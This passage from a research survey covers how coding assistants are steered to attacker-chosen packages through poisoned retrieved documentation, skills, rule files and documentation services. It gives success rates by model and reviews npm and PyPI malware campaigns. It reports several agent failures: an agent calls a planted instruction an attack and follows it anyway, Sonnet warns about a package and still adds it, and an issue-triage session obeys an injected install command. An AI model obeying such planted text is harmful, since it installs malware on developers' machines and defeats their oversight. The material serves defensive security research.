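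If popularity explains a model's recommendations, the model should recommend packages roughly in proportion to how many independent projects use them, as the library recommender CrossRec did. Researchers can test this without the training data. A package that a model often recommends but hardly anyone uses would deserve a closer look, although the model could also be recommending it because its name fits the request unusually well.

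A campaign is also a more likely cause of a recommendation if the recommendation appears only in models whose training data postdates the campaign. Outsiders have few other tests for most production models, because the companies do not publish their training data.

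## 2025–2026: steering through documentation, rule files and skills

An attacker can also choose which package a model recommends by putting the package's name in text that the model reads while it works. The planted text only has to outweigh the model's training for one answer, so the attacker doesn't need to change the model's weights, as training-data poisoning does.

When a request leaves the choice of library open, models mostly pick from a few well-known ones, which is the obstacle to steering them toward an attacker's package. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked two models 100 times each to complete a line of Python that imports a machine learning package. DeepSeek-V3 wrote `sklearn` every time. GPT-4o wrote `sklearn` 89 times and `scikit-learn`, the distribution name of the same library, nine times.

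These 100 trials used a temperature of 0, which leaves almost no randomness, so the repetition adds little evidence. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a third model, Qwen3, still overwhelmingly chose `sklearn` at temperatures up to 1, which is stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the test, the answers included both TensorFlow and PyTorch.

A model with such a preference will almost never choose an obscure package. But if its input names the package and gives a reason to use it, the model can copy the name, even if the name did not appear in its training data.

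### Getting a document retrieved and followed

Many coding assistants look up documentation before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the system that Ye and colleagues built, a program splits documents into pieces. A separate model, the retriever, turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and compares the two:

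similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖)

E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the question and the document. The result is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same subject. The system passes the ten most similar pieces to the language model along with the question.

The attacker must therefore get the poisoned document among those ten pieces and make the model follow it instead of what it learned in training. Ye and colleagues started with genuine code documents about a library. To get them retrieved, they added short strings that moved the documents' embeddings closer to those of likely questions. To influence the model, they added code comments that recommended the attacker's package over the real library. Since an attacker doesn't know what users will ask, the researchers used 80% of their programming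 questions to prepare the documents and the other 20% to test them.

The tests covered Python, Rust and JavaScript. For seven of the libraries, the table shows how often six models imported the attacker's package instead, and how many of the ten retrieved pieces were poisoned on average.

| Library | Poisoned pieces in top ten | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
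|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 7.4 | 3.2% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python) | 6.9 | 2.3% | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| NumPy (Python) | 4.8 | 1.5% | 19.4% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| scraper (Rust) | 9.4 | 28.6% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| serde_json (Rust) | 7.0 | 17.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 51.2% |
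| moment (JavaScript) | 2.3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 16.3% | 14.0% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 1.7 | 0% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

Ye and colleagues summarise their results as success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but only GPT-4o mini reached that level for matplotlib, and the highest rate for seaborn was 53%. All the seaborn rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably tested it with only 15 questions.

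The researchers attribute the low rates in JavaScript to the language's more flexible ways of loading packages. But the table shows that only about two of the ten retrieved pieces were poisoned, which may be a simpler explanation. Retrieval also mattered in Python. When the researchers used a plain recommendation without improving the documents' rank, about three of the ten pieces were poisoned and GPT-4o mini imported the false matplotlib 19% of the time. With the full attack, those figures rose to seven pieces and 68%.

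The kind of name also mattered. Ye and colleagues imitated each library's name in a different way, so the table doesn't show cleanly which libraries are easiest to replace. Names that added a word suggesting safety or a newer version did well. Misspellings, which ordinary typosquatting relies on, did worse, probably because models tend to correct them. Even a name containing "malware" reached 53% with both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

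### How little poison is enough

Ye and colleagues also report that the attack can work when only 0.01% of the whole document collection is poisoned. They measured this for matplotlib with DeepSeek-V3, where the attack's success rate began to rise at about that point. But the collection covered many subjects, and 0.01% of it was about 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, which are the ones that compete for the ten places. The open web has far more pages about matplotlib, so 3% of them would be a large number.

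As with training-data poisoning, a niche library is an easier target because it has fewer competing pages. The attacker's strings must also suit the victim's retriever. When Ye and colleagues switched to retrievers they had not prepared the documents for, GPT-4o mini's rate for pandas fell from 36% to between 1% and 30%. For scikit-learn, it fell from 45% to 13% with one retriever and to zero with the other two. Commercial systems often rerank the results before passing them to the model, which could weaken the attack further.

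The researchers also misled GitHub Copilot with a manipulated reference file, but this was a single example and doesn't establish a success rate.

### A preference written into a skill

A retrieved document affects one answer, and only if the retriever picks it. Text in a skill can influence every task without having to win a search. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, call the use of a skill for this purpose "Dependency Steering". They measure success by the targeted hallucination rate, or THR:

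THR(S) = (1/|Q|) × Σ E[1(p ∈ Deps(M(S, q)))], summed over all requests q in Q

S is the skill, Q is a set of ordinary programming requests, and M(S, q) is the model's output for request q with that skill loaded. Deps is the set of packages named in the output's import lines, install commands and dependency lists. 1(...) is 1 if the attacker's package, p, is in that set and 0 if not. E is the average of this value over repeated runs. If the package appears in every run for one request, half the runs for a second and none for a third, the THR is 50%.

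The THR is therefore calculated per generation, for one chosen name. "Hallucination" is a loose term here because the model copies the name from the skill instead of inventing it.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models on Python coding prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' collection, which has two sets written by a language model and two sets of Stack Overflow questions. In the main experiment, they tried to make the models use a package of their own instead of `requests`, the usual Python library for fetching web pages. They started with plain instructions that named the package, then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the added text and kept the approaches that worked best. The table shows each model's lowest and highest THR across the four sets.

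| Model | Plain instruction | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5–12.9% | 39.4–78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.0–19.4% | 21.4–36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15.4–66.7% | 31.8–89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.5–62.9% | 52.2–94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 16.7–87.5% | 62.1–100% |

The largest Qwen model followed even a plain instruction in most of its answers to the model-written requests, so optimising the wording could add little. Llama followed the plain instruction much less often, and the optimised wording made a large difference.

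All three Qwen models had lower rates on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, which real developers wrote. The 32B model's optimised rates were 62% and 64% on those sets, compared with 100% and 97% on the others. The lower figures are probably closer to what an attacker could expect in practice. They are rough, though, because judging by the percentages, the Qwen test sets seem to have had only about 20 to 40 requests each.

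The optimised rates are also an upper limit because Liu and colleagues rewarded only success in the main experiment, switching off the part of their scoring system that could reward natural-looking text. An attacker whose text must also satisfy a careful reader may do worse.

The attack's success also depends on the package's name. With plain instructions, a slight misspelling of `requests` had a THR of at most 14%, while a meaningless string of letters reached 47%. This supports the finding by Ye and colleagues that models correct apparent typos, although the optimised text largely overcame this tendency. When Liu and colleagues removed the package's name from the skill or heavily obscured it, the THR fell to zero, because a skill can't lead a model to a particular new package without giving its name in some form.

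The text also worked on models it was not written for. Among the Qwen models, transferred skills often had a THR above 80%. Rates on Phi-4-mini were lower, but even a skill written for that model reached only about 35%. An attacker can therefore develop a skill on a free model and expect it to work on some others. Text written for one library also transferred well to tasks for other libraries on the 7B Qwen model, the only model in that test.

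### Rule files and working agents

Liu and colleagues examined only the code that models wrote. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, let complete coding agents install the package and run the program. Many developers download rule files from public collections, and the agents read an altered file of this kind.

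The researchers built harmless substitutes for ten Python packages. Each offered the same functions as the original and printed a message when a program used it. They put these substitutes on a private copy of PyPI, where the agents could install them with the usual command. The researchers didn't install the substitutes in advance, because that would have made the attack too easy.

As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a language model rewrote the attack text over many rounds, and the researchers tested versions on a stand-in agent on their own machines to see which worked. The text was short, taking up 139 of the roughly 13,800 tokens the model received in one setup, or 1%.

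The experiments covered 13 named models and eight agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to files and commands. Six frameworks are open source (OpenHands, OpenCode, Aider, Pi, Cline and Kilo Code), and two are commercial (Claude Code and Cursor). Wang and colleagues turned off all requests for the user's approval, so the results don't show how many users would have stopped the installation.

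They report two rates. The import rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's code imports the substitute, out of the tasks where the agent normally imports the real package. The execution rate also requires the program to run and the substitute's code to start, and it counts only tasks where the agent's normal program works.

The table shows each model's lowest and highest rates across five packages (pandas, NumPy, matplotlib, SciPy and seaborn). Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and the others ran in OpenHands. All received text that the researchers had developed on Qwen3-Coder-30B.

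| Model | Import rate | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39–98% | 39–98% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20–98% | 18–96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59% | 31–58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95–100% | 72–99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75–100% | 61–100% |
| Hy3-Preview | 93–98% | 21–96% |
| Qwen3-Instruct-235B | 89–100% | 49–97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25–99% | 24–96% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 59–84% | 57–83% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67–97% | 42–95% |
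| Devstral Small 2 | 25–73% | 16–72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25–99% | 24–98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23–50% | 8–26% |

The low end for Qwen3-Coder-30B is doubtful because it comes from NumPy, for which Wang and colleagues report an import rate of 25% in one place and 82% in another, apparently for the same experiment.

GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, imported the false pandas in 98% of tasks and the false matplotlib in 94%, but the false NumPy in only 39%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed hardly any resistance. Cursor, tested with its own Composer 2.5 model and with automatic model selection, imported the substitutes in 69% to 98% of tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the commercial agents, but still imported the substitute in between almost a third and more than half of tasks, depending on the package.

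Newer and more capable models were not generally safer. Among models running in OpenHands, those that solved more tasks also tended to follow the planted instruction more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that better models follow rule files more faithfully, which is what their developers want in normal use. The framework also mattered, as the same model's import rate for NumPy ranged from 16% in OpenCode to 95% in Aider.

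NumPy was often the hardest library to replace, even though the researchers had developed the text on NumPy tasks. More popular libraries were generally harder to replace, with a median correlation of −0.69 between a library's import rate and the logarithm of its downloads. This fits the idea that a model's preference for a dominant library makes the attack less effective. But the comparison covers only five libraries, and one of them, pandas, was the easiest to replace in the main experiment even though it is among the most widely used in Python.

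Most of these tasks asked the agent to write a new file. When the agent had to reorganise an existing project, the import rate averaged only 19% and the execution rate 16%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the amount of surrounding code, which makes the planted text a smaller part of the input. The existing files also already import the real library. Much professional work involves reorganising existing projects, and the rates for new files may overstate the risk there.

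### Different assumptions

The three attacks require different actions from the victim, and the researchers stopped measuring at different points.

| | Ye and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker puts the text | A document in a searchable collection | A skill | A rule file |
| Who loads it | The retrieval system | A user who enables the skill | A user who adds the file to a project |
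| What it can affect | Answers for which the system retrieves it | Every task with the skill enabled | Every task in the project |
| Whether the package must exist for the test | No | No | Yes, on a private copy of PyPI |
| What counts as success | An import line | An import line, install command or dependency entry | An import line and, separately, running code |

A poisoned document can reach people who never chose to trust its author, but it has to outrank legitimate documents on the same subject. An attacker who uses a skill or rule file must first get someone to adopt it, after which the agent reads it every time.

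Whether a study includes package installation can change its results a great deal. Wang and colleagues analyzed 87 Claude Code tasks in which the rule file contained an instruction to replace NumPy. The agent at first used the substitute in 60 tasks (69%). In 33 of those, the program then failed because the substitute wasn't installed, and the agent went back to the real NumPy instead of installing it. The substitute remained in the final code in only 27 tasks (31%), so measuring only the first draft would have more than doubled the reported rate.

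If the package had already been installed on the machine, those 33 programs would not have failed at the import line, and the agent might never have reconsidered.

In 16 other tasks, the agent identified the instruction as suspicious and refused it, and in 11 it used the real NumPy without comment. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the instruction was an attack and complied anyway.

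### Documentation services for agents

Several services now supply coding agents with documentation to help them write code for current versions of libraries. Agents usually connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. Text that an attacker plants in one of these services can reach many users.

One of them, Context7, let library maintainers include instructions for agents in their documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the service passed these instructions on unchanged. An agent could mistake them for legitimate guidance and carry them out with whatever permissions it had on the developer's machine. Context7's operator, Upstash, released a fix in February 2026.

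A month later, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested a similar service called Context Hub, which accepts documents from outside contributors once a maintainer approves them. In LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli describes writing two false guides to well-known payment and banking services. Each guide required a package that did not exist. Claude Code then built small projects from the guides, running 80 times with each of three Anthropic models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus.

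| Result | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the false package into the project's dependencies or code | 80 | 35 | 0 |
| Added it to the project's rule file | 71 | 46 | 15 |
| Warned the user about it | 0 | 38 | 39 |

In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package and added it anyway. Opus never put it in the code or the dependency list, but in 15 runs it recorded the package in `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code's rule file, as the guides instructed. Developers normally store that file with the rest of the project, so later sessions and other team members would receive the instruction without ever contacting Context Hub.

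The largest model was the safest in Shmueli's comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to steer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Shmueli compared three models from one company, and the false guides differed from the planted rules in both content and source.

The prompts favoured the attack by telling the agent to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps. Shmueli also served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maintainers would have accepted them. SC Media quotes him as saying that the maintainers approved documentation quickly and that he found no automated scanning for package names, though he couldn't rule out internal checks. He has an interest in the result because he develops LAP, a competing service.

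Agents can also get documentation from `llms.txt`, a file in which a website lists its most important pages for language models. Common Crawl, which maintains a public web archive, analysed 584,107 of these files from July 2026 and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them.

Files written without malicious intent can also be dangerous. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers collected 8,265 such files from defence contractors and other large companies. In 120 of them, the company's own text referred to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that, when run, contacted a server they controlled. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted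 the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. The packages also reported which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

Nobody had planted text for these agents, unlike in the campaigns where attackers promote real malware to coding assistants. The case still supports the laboratory results on one important point, which is that agents on real company machines installed packages by following instructions in documentation. An attacker who could edit that documentation would not have to wait for the company to make a mistake.

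### Ordinary guidance and planted preferences

Rule files and skills exist partly to tell agents which libraries to use. A company may want its agents to use an internal package for web requests instead of `requests`, and a team may switch to a new library because it is faster or fixes a security problem. An attacker can write an instruction in the same form, with the same reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that skills commonly specify preferred libraries. Ye and colleagues note that it is also normal for code comments to recommend a package for its security or features, so a filter can't simply remove every such recommendation.

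Most of what makes the instruction harmful is not in its text. A reader would need to know who controls the package and whether anyone on the team decided to use it, and cannot establish either by looking the name up in a public registry.

In these studies, some existing detectors missed most of the planted text, while others also flagged many harmless files. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to the fact that even harmless rule files consist of instructions to a model.

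A list of approved packages avoids the need to judge the wording. But Ye and colleagues warn that strict lists could further entrench dominant libraries, because they would exclude new, legitimate packages along with the attacker's.

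## 2025–2026: malicious packages aimed at coding assistants

From October 2025, security companies reported several groups of packages that they believed were aimed at coding assistants. Their accounts of what the packages did are mostly reliable, because anyone can download a package and read its code. It is much harder to find out why a publisher chose a package's name, or whether a person or a model decided to install the package. In some reports, the only evidence on these points is that the name sounds like something a model would write.

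The best evidence of slopsquatting would be a model's answer that names the package and predates its release. Testing a model after the release gives weaker evidence, because a model with web search can find the package once it exists.

### PhantomRaven's shortened names

In October 2025, Koi Security, a company that scans software packages, reported on 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 total downloads. Each contained a script that printed "Hello, world!" and listed a dependency by web address instead of registry name. During installation, npm fetched this dependency from the publisher's server and ran its `preinstall` script. npm's website showed these packages as having no dependencies, and scanners that didn't follow the address found nothing wrong. Since version 12, npm has blocked both dependencies listed by web address and their `preinstall` scripts by default.

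Koi Security named the campaign PhantomRaven and warned that it was stealing npm tokens and GitHub credentials. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) identified 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026 and found the same script behind them. The script collected email addresses, machine details, and settings from automated build systems, but they saw no sign that it had taken secrets.

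In March 2026 the packages' author, reportedly a known security researcher, contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent. The author said the aim was to gather evidence to show organisations that they were vulnerable, and perhaps to claim bug bounties. By then, one of the servers was delivering only a harmless script. Misal and Raj softened the wording of their article, although they had earlier objected that the packages' author used more than 50 disposable accounts and never told users that the packages were research.

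Koi Security also stated that the attacker had picked names that models invent. One of its examples is `unused-imports`, which resembles the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi Security found projects that depended on PhantomRaven packages and wrote that their developers had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. But its report contains no prompt, model answer or developer statement to support this. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, writes more cautiously that the name `unused-imports` fits the pattern but that nobody can prove what the publisher intended.

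Another likely source of the short names is the settings files of public projects. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, lets developers leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-` in its settings file, so a project that uses the real plugin can contain the name `unused-imports` without the prefix. Babel, which converts new JavaScript into older forms, has a similar rule, and many PhantomRaven names are Babel plugins without their prefix. The attacker could have copied these names without using a model. A model or a person that has seen the same settings might well write the short form in an install command.

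Other names look more like dependency confusion. Eighteen of the names in Koi Security's list have a scope, such as `@gitlab-lsp/workflow-api`, and Misal and Raj found later names that match a company's private packages. The packages' author could publish the scoped names only because nobody had claimed those scopes on npm. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* describes a package whose version number jumped from 1.0.3 to 99.0.0, a tactic attackers use to get their package installed instead of a company's internal copy. Dependency confusion also fits the author's account, since Birsan had used it to collect bug bounties.

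The download total, which averages about 680 per package, includes downloads by mirrors and scanners. It doesn't show how many people installed the packages, or why. `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests AI recommendations as one cause, along with outdated instructions and existing projects that reinstall the package.

### react-codeshift

The evidence for an invented name is much better for `react-codeshift`. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Aikido researcher Eriksen, describes a search for `npx` commands that name a package nobody has published. Eriksen began with the documentation of npm packages and extended the search to GitHub in December 2025. One missing package, `react-codeshift`, appeared in more than 200 repositories.

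The name `react-codeshift` combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, which both change code automatically. Eriksen traced it to a commit (a recorded set of changes) of 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills, all written by a language model, to a public collection. At least two of the skills told agents to run `react-codeshift`, with file paths that looked like those of a genuine tool, and nobody seems to have checked the commands.

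When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it was in 237 repositories, all traceable to that one commit. About 100 were forks that kept the file in its original place, one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The name spread this far because people copied the skill without testing it. The count isn't evidence that models often invent the name, and Eriksen does not report asking any model for it.

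Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package. Over the next five days it had four, one, three, one and three. He attributes these 12 downloads to agents following the skills, since a package that nobody uses normally drops to zero. The continued downloads suggest that someone was running the command, but npm's counts don't show whether it was an agent, a person who had read the skill or another researcher looking into the name.

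An attacker who had registered the name first would have reached the same users without writing a skill. But Liu and colleagues had to assume that the attacker could get a skill adopted.

### Missing packages in companies' documentation

Agents also followed written instructions in the August 2026 test that Schneier described, in which researchers registered names from companies' `llms.txt` files. Most public information about the test comes from news reports and commentary. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The 120 files with unregistered names contained 227 install commands. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the team as Pandex and gives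 slightly different totals. It reports that the missing packages belonged to six registries, including npm and PyPI, and that the unclaimed domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses on hosting services.

The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) calls this slopsquatting. That term fits only names that a model invented, and the causes Pandex lists are mainly ordinary neglect. Some packages no longer existed, some had moved or did not exist yet, and some names contained typos. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds "hallucinated documentation" as a possible cause. None of these accounts gives the number of names for each cause.

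The evidence that agents installed the packages is stronger than for `react-codeshift`. The test packages reported which program started the installation, so the researchers didn't have to guess from download counts. According to Tom's Hardware, their server received the first contact after four minutes. A contact shows that the code ran, but some agents may have been working in isolated environments with nothing worth stealing.

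Pandex also found one case in which a hostile outsider had already claimed such a name and used it for real malware. This case matters more for assessing the threat than the speed of the test does.

So far the danger is limited to a minority of websites. Common Crawl requested an `llms.txt` file from about 5.2 million randomly chosen hosts in July 2026, and most had none.

### Nearly 800 packages in two days

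The largest campaign with a supposed link to invented names took place on npm between 4 and 6 August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* tracks 788 packages. The example it analyses, `checkout-mobile-bnpl`, is described as helping mobile apps offer "buy now, pay later" payments, but it does not do this.

The package had no install script, so npm's new default did not affect it. Developers who followed its documentation would load it in their program, and loading it was enough to download and start a second program for Windows, macOS or Linux. If the web servers holding that second program were unreachable, the package assembled it from DNS records. The Hacker News (2026) describes the second program as a combined remote-access tool and data stealer.

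The headline presents the campaign as slopsquatting, but the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) states this guess as fact in its title. OpenSourceMalware does not report comparing the names with ones that models had produced. A short program that joins words such as "checkout", "mobile" and "bnpl" could generate 788 plausible names without a language model.

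Some details suggest dependency confusion instead. The version that OpenSourceMalware analysed was numbered 35.6.9, which is strangely high for a package in a two-day campaign but would help it take precedence over a company's internal copy. The macOS program also contained addresses at a Russian bank and a Russian payment company, two of which appear to be internal package servers. The attackers may have wanted to check whether the program was running inside one of those companies. OpenSourceMalware says the addresses could also have been connection tests or decoys, so they don't prove who the targets were.

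Researchers could still learn something by asking several models for help with mobile payments, with web search turned off, and counting how many of the 788 names appear. They would also need a control list of equally plausible names made from the same words, because a model that writes many combinations of these words will match some names by chance.

OpenSourceMalware suggests the attackers may be Russian because they used a Russian domain, and it links them to an earlier campaign with similar targets and methods. It names no victims.

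### PromptMink's bait and payload

The PromptMink attackers published working packages and described them well enough that developers or agents might choose them, so they did not need a model to invent a package name. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security company ReversingLabs, Pezo (2026) explains that the attackers divided the campaign into two layers.

The first layer consisted of bait packages, such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. They listed many dependencies. Most were well-known packages with millions of downloads, but a few came from the second layer, which carried the malware. These malicious packages were disguised as small utilities and often contained altered copies of functions from popular packages. Anyone who installed a bait package also installed the malware as a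 transitive dependency.

This made the malware easy to replace. If npm removed a malicious package, the attackers published the same code under a new name and updated the bait to depend on it, while the bait kept its own name, history and reputation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The attackers publish `@hash-validator/v2`, which steals data, and add it to the bait package `@solana-launchpad/sdk` |
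| 7 October 2025 | npm removes it. The attackers publish identical code as `@validate-sdk/v2` the same day, then update the bait |
| 20 November 2025 | The security company JFrog describes part of the campaign. The attackers switch a second bait package to `@validate-sdk/v2` the same day |
| 23 February 2026 | A Python version of the malware appears on PyPI |
| 28 February 2026 | The attackers begin hiding the malware in large executable files |
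| March 2026 | They switch to smaller compiled files written in Rust |

Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted 60 packages with more than 300 published versions. The early malware searched the project folder for settings files, which often contain passwords and keys. Later versions searched much more of the machine, added the attackers' SSH key so they could log in again, and copied entire projects.

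On 28 February 2026, a commit added `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to `openpaw-graveyard`, an automated cryptocurrency trader that seems to have been an entry in a programming competition. The commit lists Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model at the time, as a co-author.

Pezo writes that the coding agent added the malware. The record shows that Claude took part in a commit that added the bait package, but not who chose it. Claude may have found the package while looking for a suitable function, or the developer may have asked for it by name. A transcript of the session could show which happened. Pezo also writes that the malware ran and gave the attackers access to the user's cryptocurrency wallets, but he reports no stolen money.

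The other user he found was Zora, an AI agent on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. In January 2026 Zora wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed. Zora's owner also commented on this on X. This is better evidence that an agent preferred the package for its features, although a model's later account of a choice isn't a reliable record of how the model made that choice.

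### Did the attackers write for models?

ReversingLabs believes the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to attract coding agents. Pezo writes in one passage that the agents "might have been" the real targets, but in another that the packages have deceived agents more successfully than people.

He bases the first claim on the number of packages and on documentation that praised how well each one did its job. Both would also help attract human developers, who search npm for a package that fits their task and read its description. The attackers used a language model to write much of the code, and one file still contained the model's offer to "also obfuscate the README a bit". A simpler explanation for the enthusiastic descriptions, then, is that the same model may have written them without the attackers planning to influence other models.

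The claim that agents were deceived by the packages more often than people has little support. Two users are too few for a comparison, and one of them was found on a forum for AI agents, where a human victim is unlikely to appear. Pezo gives no figures on people who installed the packages.

He also argues that the attackers moved the malware into executable files because models cannot easily read them. But ordinary scanners also have trouble with such files, and elsewhere in his report he attributes the change to npm repeatedly removing the earlier packages.

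The method is plausible because an attacker can ask a model for help with a cryptocurrency project, see which package it picks, and rewrite the malicious package's documentation until the model picks that one. Ye and colleagues had shown that a recommendation in retrieved documentation can override a model's usual choice of library. But nobody has found drafts, test prompts or messages showing that the PromptMink attackers did this.

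Outside researchers could test whether the documentation worked by giving agents tasks that the bait packages claimed to solve, using a private copy of the registry with the malware removed. If the agents chose the bait much less often after the researchers replaced its description with a plain one, the wording would be responsible. The test would not show what the attackers intended.

The attribution to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, also relies on indirect clues. The attackers targeted cryptocurrency developers, hosted a server on Vercel, developed one package over six months and used server addresses typical of the group. Many criminals target cryptocurrency or use Vercel, so the server addresses and the overlap with other campaigns attributed to North Korea are stronger clues. Pezo considers the evidence strong, but he infers the link from the group's habits and does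 not identify a person or account.

### Slopsquatting, promotion and undecided cases

The cases sort as follows by how the name reached the person or agent that installed the package.

| Case | Source of the name | Mechanism | Documented victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| react-codeshift | A language model that wrote skills | Slopsquatting, by a researcher | None |
| PromptMink | The attackers | Promotion of a real package | Two users, with no reported theft |
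| PhantomRaven | Shortened plugin names, private packages and others | Undecided, with signs of dependency confusion | None named |
| npm campaign of August 2026 | Unknown | Undecided | None named |
| Names in `llms.txt` files | Old, moved or mistyped packages, perhaps some invented ones | Registration of names found in documentation, undecided for any single name | A few dozen contacts in a harmless test |

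`react-codeshift` is therefore the only clear case of slopsquatting among them, and registering it prevented an attack. For PromptMink, "promotion" describes the bait's effect on anyone who found it, whether or not the attackers meant it for models.

Two related incidents affected more machines but had different causes. In January 2026, an attacker opened an issue, a kind of public error report, in the GitHub project of the coding assistant Cline. An automated Claude session that sorted these reports read the issue's title, which contained an instruction to install a package from a particular repository. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attack ended with an unwanted AI agent on thousands of systems. The attack began with planted text similar to that tested in rule files and skills, but it reached the victims through a compromise of Cline itself, not through a package suggestion from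 their own assistants.

In the other incident, described by Sophos, Claude acted as the attacker during a security test. It read a document that told developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, so it registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded malware. Fifteen real systems downloaded the malware in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner. Scanners are usually not counted as victims, but the malware stole credentials from this one that gave access to more of the company's network.

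The public reports on the five cases in the table identify two users of packages that carried malware, both in the PromptMink case, and do not confirm theft from either. The true number of users is probably higher, because those two were found through a forum post and a public code repository, and an agent that installs a malicious package in a company's private project leaves no such public record.

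## 2026: how often newer models invent names, and who registers them

Reports of attacks are a poor measure of how often models still invent package names, because most invented names never lead to an incident. Churilov made the largest measurement of recent models by rerunning the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used in 2024. In November 2026 he published a fourth version of his paper, which replaces the widely quoted range of 4.62–6.10% and the count of 127 names that all his models had invented.

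### Five models and 199,840 answers

Churilov tested one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, and four commercial ones: GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. In late April 2026, each model answered 39,969 prompts once, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Five of Sonnet's answers are missing, leaving 199,840 in total.

A program collected the package names from install commands and import lines. In November, Churilov looked up each name on the live registries, using two independent methods per registry and repeating both the next day. He counted a name as missing only if all four checks failed to find it. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, so that a name registered afterwards still counted as invented.

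| Model | Invented share of mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

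GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate but the lowest generation-level rate, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Leaving out these refusals raises its generation-level rate to about 3.1%, in the middle of the group. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so other settings might give different results.

For every model, the share of package mentions that were invented was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher in Python than in JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite. Churilov suggests that Python's more varied naming conventions give a model more ways to combine parts into a wrong name. npm's size may also contribute because, as Krishna and colleagues suggested, an invented name is more likely to exist there already.

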